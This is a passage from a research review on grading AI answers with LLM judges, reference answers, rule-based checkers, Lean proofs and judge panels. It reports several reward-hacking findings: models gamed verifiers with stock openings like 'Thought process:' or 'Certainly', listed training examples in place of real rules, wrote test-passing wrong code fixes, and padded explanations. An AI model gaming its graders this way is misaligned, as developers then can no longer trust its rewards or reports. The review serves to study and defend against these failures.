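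Five of the six judges were most accurate with the marking scheme alone, and only o3 did better when a reference was added. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes training a small model to write proofs, also reports that adding a reference proof to a marking scheme made grading slightly worse. A better-chosen reference may avoid this. In *RefGrader* (2025), the grader first picked the reference solution most similar to the student's approach, and its marks improved. Still, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) relied on human experts for its main results, even though its automatic grader had a reference solution and guidelines.

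Essays are even harder to judge. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) found that marking guidance did not help models rank 55 sets of physics essays in the same order as human markers. But the human markers hardly agreed with each other either (average rank correlation 0.05), so there may have been no reliable ranking for the models to match.

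### What the reference leaves out

Even when a question has one correct answer, the reference list of accepted answers may be out of date or lack a different name for the same person. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 624 answers to factual questions. A judge that saw only the list accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the list was incomplete.

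A grader called FactForm accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it finds a false statement about what the question asked. If there is no match, it uses facts from Wikipedia, which it searches for using only the question so that a misleading answer can't influence which evidence it finds.

On new questions, FactForm made far smaller errors than the judge with only the list when grading correct answers, but larger ones when grading wrong answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers fell short of a full score by an average of 0.082 with FactForm and 0.198 with the other judge. Wrong answers scored an average of 0.073 with FactForm and 0.027 with the other judge. FactForm is better for measuring how often a model is right. The stricter judge may be better for training, where accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm.

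A gap in the reference can also let an error through. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested judges on 300 claims, each with an added false statement on a point the reference didn't mention. A panel with the reference accepted 42 of them (14%), including many that a panel without it had rejected. The judges with the reference were checking for contradictions, and the added statements didn't contradict anything in it. A persuasive model could exploit this by matching the reference on the main point and putting its false claims elsewhere.

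### When the reference is wrong

A judge that finds a reference implausible may ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference they saw. The judges were supposed to accept an answer that matched the false reference and reject the original correct answer.

On science exam questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's judging accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejects everything would score 50%, and the judges' most common mistake was to reject answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, but larger models didn't generally follow the reference more closely. With stricter instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy still dropped by 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points.

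For catching wrong answers, overriding the reference isn't obviously a fault, because the answers GPT-4o rejected were false. But a judge might also override a correct reference because its own knowledge is mistaken or out of date. Lee and colleagues also tested judges on questions the judges had themselves answered wrongly. Reassuringly, the judges graded about as accurately when given the true reference as when given their own wrong answer as the reference. They also followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly, where their knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

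Judges in the physics experiments made the opposite mistake. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions, giving the models no solution, the correct solution or a false one. They made the false solutions by changing the correct ones, for example by reversing a sign or multiplying a value by ten. They averaged the five models' marks and measured how far the average was from the human marks, as a fraction of the marks available.

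| What the judges saw | Average marking error |
|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.083 |
| No solution | 0.127 |
| False solution | 0.316 |

A false solution was therefore much worse than none. The judges often gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it disagreed with the false solution. Their instructions, which were to compare the answer with the solution and be strict, encouraged this. The ranking of answers suffered less. The correlation between the judges' marks and human marks fell from 0.89 with correct solutions to 0.77 with false ones.

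The two studies probably differ because they used different kinds of falsehood. Lee and colleagues' random replacements were often absurd, such as a name from outside football in answer to a question about goalkeepers. Plausible replacements usually caused smaller drops in accuracy. A judge would have to redo the calculation to notice a misplaced decimal point in a physics solution, and the reference is meant to make that unnecessary.

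Neither study tests the most dangerous case, in which the answering model and the reference share a natural mistake. Few of the physics answers would have contained the same artificial error as the false solution. But if a model wrote the reference, a similar model could easily make the same mistake, and the judge would see an answer that matches the reference.

### Judges that write their own reference

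When no reference is available, the judge can try to solve the problem first and compare the answer with its own. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with eleven judges in *Do Before You Judge*. In ordinary grading with step-by-step reasoning, all of them were too lenient. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

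On those questions, judging with a self-written reference worked better than ordinary grading when the judge could answer more than about half of them correctly, and worse when it could not. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will vary between tasks.

A simple calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose a judge solves a share s of the problems, however difficult they are for the answering model, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let c be the probability that a wrong answer matches the judge's when the judge is also wrong. Then

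false negative rate = 1 − s

false positive rate = (1 − s) × c

A judge that solves half the problems and grades against its own answers rejects half of all correct answers. If there are ten options and the judge and the model it grades both pick wrong ones at random, their wrong answers match one time in nine, and the judge accepts only about 6% of wrong answers. If their wrong answers match half the time, it accepts 25%. A self-written reference therefore protects least against errors that the judge would make itself.

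Lin and colleagues' judges didn't have to follow their own answers this strictly, because they were also told to work through the problem again. The study measured F1 scores on correct answers, not false positive rates, so it doesn't show how many persuasive wrong answers the method would stop.

Judges may compare answers with their own even when they aren't told to. When Kumar and colleagues hid the question from a judge that had no reference, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, and it rejected 20% of correct answers instead of 54%. They suggest that seeing the question had led the judge to settle on an answer and reject anything different. The prompt wording also changed, so this explanation is uncertain.

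A self-written reference is only as reliable as the model that wrote it, and a trusted one requires someone to know the answer already. Han and colleagues could calculate trusted references because other researchers had collected thousands of device records, and Yan and colleagues took theirs from existing question sets. Developers can train a model on questions with known answers and hope that what it learns carries over to others. But no trusted answer exists for a question that nobody has solved, and a reference from another model would itself need a judge.

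## Do automatically checked rewards remove the problem?

A judge with a reference answer can still make mistakes when comparing a response to it. When the comparison is simple enough, developers can write a program to do the comparison and use the result as the training reward.

### How a program assigns the reward

An answer checker finds the final answer in a solution, usually by looking for a box or a fixed phrase. It then converts that answer to a standard form and compares it with the stored answer. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

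None of these programs uses the explanation around the answer, so confident wording and extra length don't increase the reward. Neither would the remarks from an imagined judge that Kenton and colleagues' model learned to write.

Automatic checkers can reject a correct answer because of its format. For example, a checker that can't convert units may reject "180 minutes" because the stored answer is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common checkers on a strong model's solutions to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder set. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct answers. The checkers also rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved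 problems whose answers are harder to compare.

### What a checker's errors cost

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and described their effect with a simple model. If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, then

average reward = FPR + J × r, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Most of this training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the average reward for a problem from the reward of each answer to it. This removes the FPR term, so the errors scale down the learning signal by the factor J, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers. The same difference determined whether the proposer could still learn from a harsh debate judge.

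The table applies the model to two checkers that one of the reviewed studies measured on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It assumes that half the answers are correct.

| | Rule-based checker | Model-based verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negative rate | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Average reward, correct answers | 0.896 | 0.838 |
| Average reward, wrong answers | 0 | 0.336 |
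| Average reward, all answers | 0.448 | 0.587 |
| Correct answers' lead over the average | 0.448 | 0.251 |
| Rewarded answers that are wrong | 0% | 28.6% |

The model-based verifier gives more reward than the other checker but provides only 56% as much training signal per answer. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this barely changes the comparison because the standard deviation is almost the same for both checkers here.

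Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. If p is the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p falls towards zero, and the checker's errors only slow it down. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. The last term is zero when p is 1, so a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training a small model to write Python, and found the predicted turning point at J = 0.

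Real training runs are finite, so slower learning can still leave a model less accurate when training ends. Gupta and Joshi report that one model in that experiment reached 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Noise also affects some models more than others. In another study they reviewed, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

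### Why a rare error can do more damage than a common one

In the model, errors are random, but many checkers make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and the AI being trained can learn to produce that feature.

Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also any answer that contains a particular word. The word appears in 5% of wrong answers, so J starts at 0.95, better than either checker in the table. But the checker rewards every answer with the word and only about a fifth of the others. Training therefore makes the word more common, and the false positive rate climbs towards 100%.

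Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding faults to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Accuracy reached 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" version and 0.6% with the "python" version, according to Gupta and Joshi.

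When the model used "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did the arithmetic as usual. It stopped improving once nearly every answer earned a reward. When it used "python", it wrote something like a program and made up the output, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and accuracy levelled off early. When they changed it to accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse because the model learned to miss in that direction. A low false positive rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe.

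Consistent false negatives did much less harm. With a checker that rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answers earned a reward at first. The Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

These faults were artificial and easy to trigger. Real faults can matter less. Gupta and Joshi studied incomplete unit tests and found that the gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. After 800 steps, the model hadn't learned to exploit the gaps.

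### Wrong answers that pass

Developers can look for faults in a checker before training by generating many wrong answers and seeing which ones pass, a technique called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried this on checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (requests to other software) and 56% of wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none.

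Those rates show what bugs can do but don't measure how common they are. Ray's test of math-verify, an open-source answer checker that developers use, is better evidence of what happens in practice. The checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared somewhere in the text, but the solution never gave it as the final answer. Not every developer would count that as wrong. A stricter checker rejected all 60 wrong answers and still accepted all 40 correct ones.

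Unit tests are harder to repair because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write bug fixes that would pass a project's tests without solving the problem. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Rajan then ran each passing fix alongside the official one to see whether they behaved differently.

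With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently from the official one. With the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. The false positive rate of a set of tests therefore depends on the attacker, because a better model finds more gaps. The higher figure overstates the danger somewhat, since some differences may be harmless. A fix behaved differently on an input described in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks.

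Models that nobody had asked to cheat also wrote wrong fixes that passed their tests. Rajan examined 873 passing fixes from the data used to train a coding model. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of these fixes skipped the exact case that the test checked. No person labelled the fixes, and estimates ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer.

### Gaming a checker during training

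Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find the rule that separates them, for example that trains with a red car go east. The checker tests only whether the model's rule gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

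GPT-5 nano got past the checker without a real rule on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while GPT-5 did so once. More reasoning made this more common, with GPT-5 mini's count rising from 0 at low effort to 18 at medium and 59 at high. Some answers hid the list inside something that looked like a rule, which might also fool a person reading quickly.

The team caught these answers by renaming the trains and rerunning the check, which a real rule still passes but a list of the original names fails.

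Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards take this shortcut. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because two of the OLMo 3 models trained this way never took it, and the team had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Better evidence comes from their experiment training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. With the original check, the reward began to diverge from true performance after about 250 steps, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The gap stayed near zero with the renaming check.

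### Right answers by wrong methods

A checker that compares final answers can reward bad reasoning even if it marks every answer correctly. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that reached the correct answer by guessing, searching or spotting a pattern instead of by the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model.

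Excluding correct answers that were not properly derived can change which model looks better. GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than Kimi K3 (48.1% versus 46.9%), but fewer that were both correct and properly derived (38.0% versus 41.7%).

Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because their automatic detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified. But their figures imply that experts had approved about a third of the solutions the detector flagged. In the sample that experts labelled, the detector flagged 32.4% of solutions and the experts 35.2%, because its missed shortcuts and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Outside that sample, the true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

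Some shortcuts are also valid ways to get an answer. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with that product. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer is correct. The shortcut is a problem for someone measuring mathematical insight, but not for someone who just needs the primes. A guessed formula that happens to fit is more worrying, because a model that learns to guess will sometimes guess wrong where no checker is available.

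*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the reward ignores the reasoning. The team's model explained the decisions of a program that allows or blocks requests based on ten features, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the team could calculate exactly which features determined each decision. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well the features it cited matched the real ones, with penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

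A checker that scored only the decision ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. This was almost inevitable, because a checker that ignores the explanations has no basis for ranking them, so the training results are more informative.

| Training reward | True score before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score for the reasons | 0.731 | 0.871 |
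| Decision only | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited reasons are sufficient | 0.731 | 0.667 |

Rewarding only the decision taught the model almost nothing. Every sampled answer soon gave the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

Rewarding sufficient reasons did more harm. That checker did not penalize citing irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The harm appeared in all ten repeat runs, but its size varied, and the models had only about 4 billion parameters.

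### When a model does the checking

Rule-based checkers reject so many correct answers that developers often add a language model to compare answers with the reference. While training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, Huang and colleagues used a language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected.

| Checker | Best average accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | None seen |
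| Rules, then an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% | None seen |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned for checking | 55.6% | From about step 450 |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier on a fixed set of answers. It recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and was right more often when it accepted an answer. But during training, the answering model learned to earn rewards with a single symbol or a long string of nonsense, a weakness in the verifier that accuracy on the fixed set had not revealed.

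A model-based verifier reads text, so wording can sway it. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues prefaced wrong answers with phrases such as a claim to know that the answer is correct. The verifier accepted 21.7% of these answers before fine-tuning and 35% after.

Replies with no answer can also pass. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave verifiers the question, the reference answer and a reply such as "Thought process:" or a single colon. On general-knowledge questions, the most successful of ten such replies got past Qwen2.5-72B 70.5% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9%, Claude 4 4.1% and o1 3.4%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted any one of them at most 15.7% of the time, so being larger did not protect a model. The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed and the model began to produce almost only such openings.

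These verifiers are old now. In the solar cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted almost no wrong answers when it had the reference answer, but nobody had optimised those wrong answers to fool it.

Some changes make model-based verifiers harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a verifier's training data, and it then rejected nearly all such replies. They didn't train a model against the improved verifier. Huang and colleagues trained a model against xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. They suggest that writing out reasoning makes a verifier easier to mislead.

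Rules remain the safer choice where they work well, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when answers are hard to check by rule. False positives that the model being trained can trigger do the most harm, so a developer has reason to tolerate quite a few rejections of correct answers before adding a model-based verifier.

### Which tasks have a check?

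Programs can check short answers, software with good tests, formal proofs and some of the work of AI agents, which act through other software. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) sets agents tasks in a simulated smartphone and records the changes they should make, such as adding a calendar event. Its checker compares exact details by rule and uses a model only for flexible text, such as the wording of a message. On 450 runs labelled by people, 99% of the runs the checker accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a model judging alone.

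Nobody has a comparable automatic check for whether an essay's argument is sound or a piece of advice is wise. The research group Epoch AI notes that even in mathematics, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test with little computation. Programs can check solutions to many more of these problems if the proofs are written in a formal language.

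### What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A proof that passes Lean's checker establishes the formal statement, however long or strange the argument is. The checker doesn't test whether that statement is the one people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. The intended statement is that there is some point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Swapping the order of "some x" and "every y" gives the statement that for every point y, there is some point x where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because x can be y itself, so a correct proof of it doesn't show that the function reaches a maximum.

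Small conventions can have the same effect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems written in Lean, lists subtraction as one source of mistakes, because 2 − 3 equals 0 with Lean's natural numbers.

Such errors are common enough to affect published tests. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used sets of Lean problems. Automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and mechanically confirmed 398 of them, including supposed theorems that have counterexamples. Depending on the fault, models looked better or worse than they were.

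The risk grows when a model also translates the problem into Lean. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated 227 statements. Lean accepted 198 as well-formed, but only 131 met the researchers' standard for preserving the meaning.

Translation can even repair an error the checker was supposed to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often the student had made a small slip that Lean's checker rejected, and the system kept rewriting the step until the checker accepted a version the student hadn't written.

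People still have to check the formal statement, even when nobody needs to read the proof. For its collection of 68 conjectures, Epoch AI took most statements from the *Formal Conjectures* library and had the mathematician Tom Bloom review those that a model had translated. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told a Lean forum that an AI system had proved one of Paul Erdős's problems, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

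## Does a panel of judges catch what one judge misses?

When no program can check an answer and no reference answer is available, developers can still combine the verdicts of several judges. The usual argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

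Suppose nine judges each give the right verdict 70% of the time. Their majority is right whenever at least five of them are, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, i) × 0.7ⁱ × 0.3⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of nine. All nine would be wrong only about once in 51,000 answers, and a unanimous verdict would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

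The theorem also implies that a majority vote does worse than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If each judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority of nine is right only 10% of the time. A judge who is reliable on average can still be wrong more than half the time on particular answers, and persuasive wrong answers are by definition among them. If an answer tends to persuade every member of a panel, adding similar judges makes the panel more likely to accept it.

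### Nine judges worth about two

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of fooling each judge, a majority of nine accepts only 10% of them. But suppose a quarter of the wrong answers are convincing and fool each judge 90% of the time, while the rest fool each judge 10% of the time. A single judge still accepts 30% overall, but the panel accepts 25%, because voting screens out nearly all the less convincing answers and lets nearly all the convincing ones through.

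A formula from survey statistics measures how much this kind of overlap costs. If k judges are equally error-prone and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.391 between judges, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

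The correlation of 0.391 comes from an experiment in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

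Each judge was right 64% to 72% of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

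Some of those 51 may not be real mistakes, since people often disagreed about the pairs too. But the judges also shared errors on clear cases. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges counted as 2.67 independent judges. When they reasoned step by step, their errors overlapped more, and they counted as only 1.94. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 5.8.

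### Stronger judges share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap between judges' errors in a panel of ten. The panel consisted of five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, which chose the better of two responses. The average error correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The team then compared panels of small and frontier models on 400 of the same pairs.

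| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing judges from several companies does not guarantee that they err independently. Three judges from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kohli also found that models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones.

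Adding weak judges to strong ones raised the effective number, but the three strongest judges still had the most accurate majority. The effective number measures how much the judges overlap, not how good they are, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict a majority's accuracy. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier judges were only slightly better than the small ones, and the mixed panel had the most accurate majority.

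Overlap also matters to anyone using a panel to compare two models. When the team counted every vote as independent evidence, up to 28% of its comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when each question counted only once.

### Panels against the best single judge

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed every three-judge panel from the best five of 16 small judges. The judges had the reference answer and ruled on solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The table compares the best of these panels with the best single judge, and does the same for Kohli's nine-judge panel on four tasks.

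| Task | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions, with a reference (Laddha and colleagues) | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Sentence pairs, main set (Kohli) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations (Kohli) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two responses (Kohli) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The 0.06-point lead in the first row is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points. On three of Kohli's tasks, the weaker judges outvoted the best one often enough to make the panel worse. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

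This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell which judge is best, and a panel protects against picking a bad one. On Kohli's main set, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. Kohli notes that an influential 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge.

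Discussion among the judges made them less accurate. In Laddha and colleagues' version, three judges gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and could change their minds over up to five rounds. The best group of different models ended at 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member judging alone. The team suspects that a confident wrong verdict sometimes persuaded a judge that started out right. Discussion didn't make the human judges of the October 2026 debates more accurate either, though voting in groups of three helped them slightly.

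### Do other judges catch confident mistakes?

Developers sometimes accept a cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to a better judge. This works only if the cheap judge is rarely wrong when its confidence is high, and the better judge catches mistakes in the cases it receives. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These models and three ordinary language models rated essays, dialogues and other texts against the same criteria, with human ratings as the correct answers.

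The team took 84 of the most confident errors by one decision model, Jev, and checked the three language models' answers to the same cases. The language models matched Jev's wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. For the other decision model, the match rate was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. A panel's median rating was never significantly better than the rating of its most accurate member.

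Many of these errors are debatable. People who rated the same text had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Jev and the language models also tended to rate work lower than people did, so the errors they shared were often harsh ratings rather than wrong answers that had fooled them all. The experiment still shows that a judge built very differently can make the same mistakes.

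### Why persuasive answers are hard to outvote

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus two errors, one shared by all the judges and one specific to that judge. Averaging the scores reduces the individual errors but not the shared one. Disagreement between judges reflects only the individual errors. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish it from an answer that really is that much better.

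Selection then makes the shared error matter more. Suppose best-of-N picks the answer with the highest average score, and large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Apart from any constant error on the question, the panel on average overrates the chosen answer by at most

√(2v × ln N)

where v is the variance of the error in the average score. For equally noisy judges, v is one judge's variance divided by n_eff. A panel worth 2.18 judges therefore reaches the same limit with about 150 samples as a single judge does with 10, since 10^2.18 ≈ 151. The panel delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it, and a model in training can try many thousands of answers.

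Zhou tested whether errors that one judge had encouraged would also fool other judges. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first trained on its own verdicts, and then judges not involved in the training graded its answers.

| Judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion), used in training | 65% → 91% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48% → 57% |
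| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 76% → 92% |
| Small Qwen3, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% → 55% |

Even when all three judges had to accept an answer, the panel accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training. If the judges had erred independently at their new rates, all three would still have accepted 47% of them, so most of the panel's failure came from how often each judge was fooled. The training never used the Llama and Gemma judges, but it produced answers that persuaded them too.

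### Training against a panel

Few researchers have trained a model against a panel, and the 2026 tests all use small models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) combined several reward models into panels. These panels resisted reward hacking better than single reward models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some reward hacks still worked because every member made similar errors.

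Zhou's panel was stricter than a majority vote because it rewarded an answer only if judges from all three families accepted it. During training, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the model's accuracy did not change. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, which was not part of the reward, accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after. Training on one judge had raised the Qwen3 judge's rate only to 77%, although on a larger set of problems. To satisfy three judges at once, the model apparently had to find wrong answers that would convince a wider range of judges.

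Zhou's terse answer format kept accuracy near 20%. By contrast, Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, let their model write out its solutions to similar school mathematics problems. When the model trained on its own judgments, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to insist that no other conclusion was logical.

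Averaging the scores of four judges from different developers made the reward smoother, but training still collapsed in the same way, with the model settling on stock phrases that most of the judges approved of. One of the four judges was the model itself, which changed during training, so the panel wasn't fully independent of the model it graded. Showing a single judge the correct answers to just 1% of the training problems helped much more, and accuracy fell only slightly.

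Panels can also repeat a single judge's mistake of rejecting correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". Strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic, and so did a majority vote of five judges. After training on that vote, one model refused to name 85% of the former capitals it had known, and the other refused to name 95%, although the training questions included only twelve such capitals that the models had answered correctly.

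The wrong answers that a lenient judge accepted did much less lasting damage in this experiment. The models memorised them for specific questions, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. Voting is best at removing one-off errors like these, but the errors it left in did carry over to new questions. This pattern may not hold when the model also writes an argument for its answer, because a misleading style can carry over from one problem to the next, as it did in the mathematics experiments.

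### When a panel is worth having

Panels still help when a large part of the error is random. Afrin and Shihab had a panel of five judges pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Only 10% of the panel's picks were correct because the answering model was very weak, but that was 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overrated its picks less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than a plain average.

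Disagreement among judges can also show where human review is needed. Kohli's nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. The panel was right on 90.9% of those pairs and 63.1% of the rest. If people had reviewed all 681 disagreements, they would have seen 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. The other 29 were pairs on which all nine judges chose the same wrong label.

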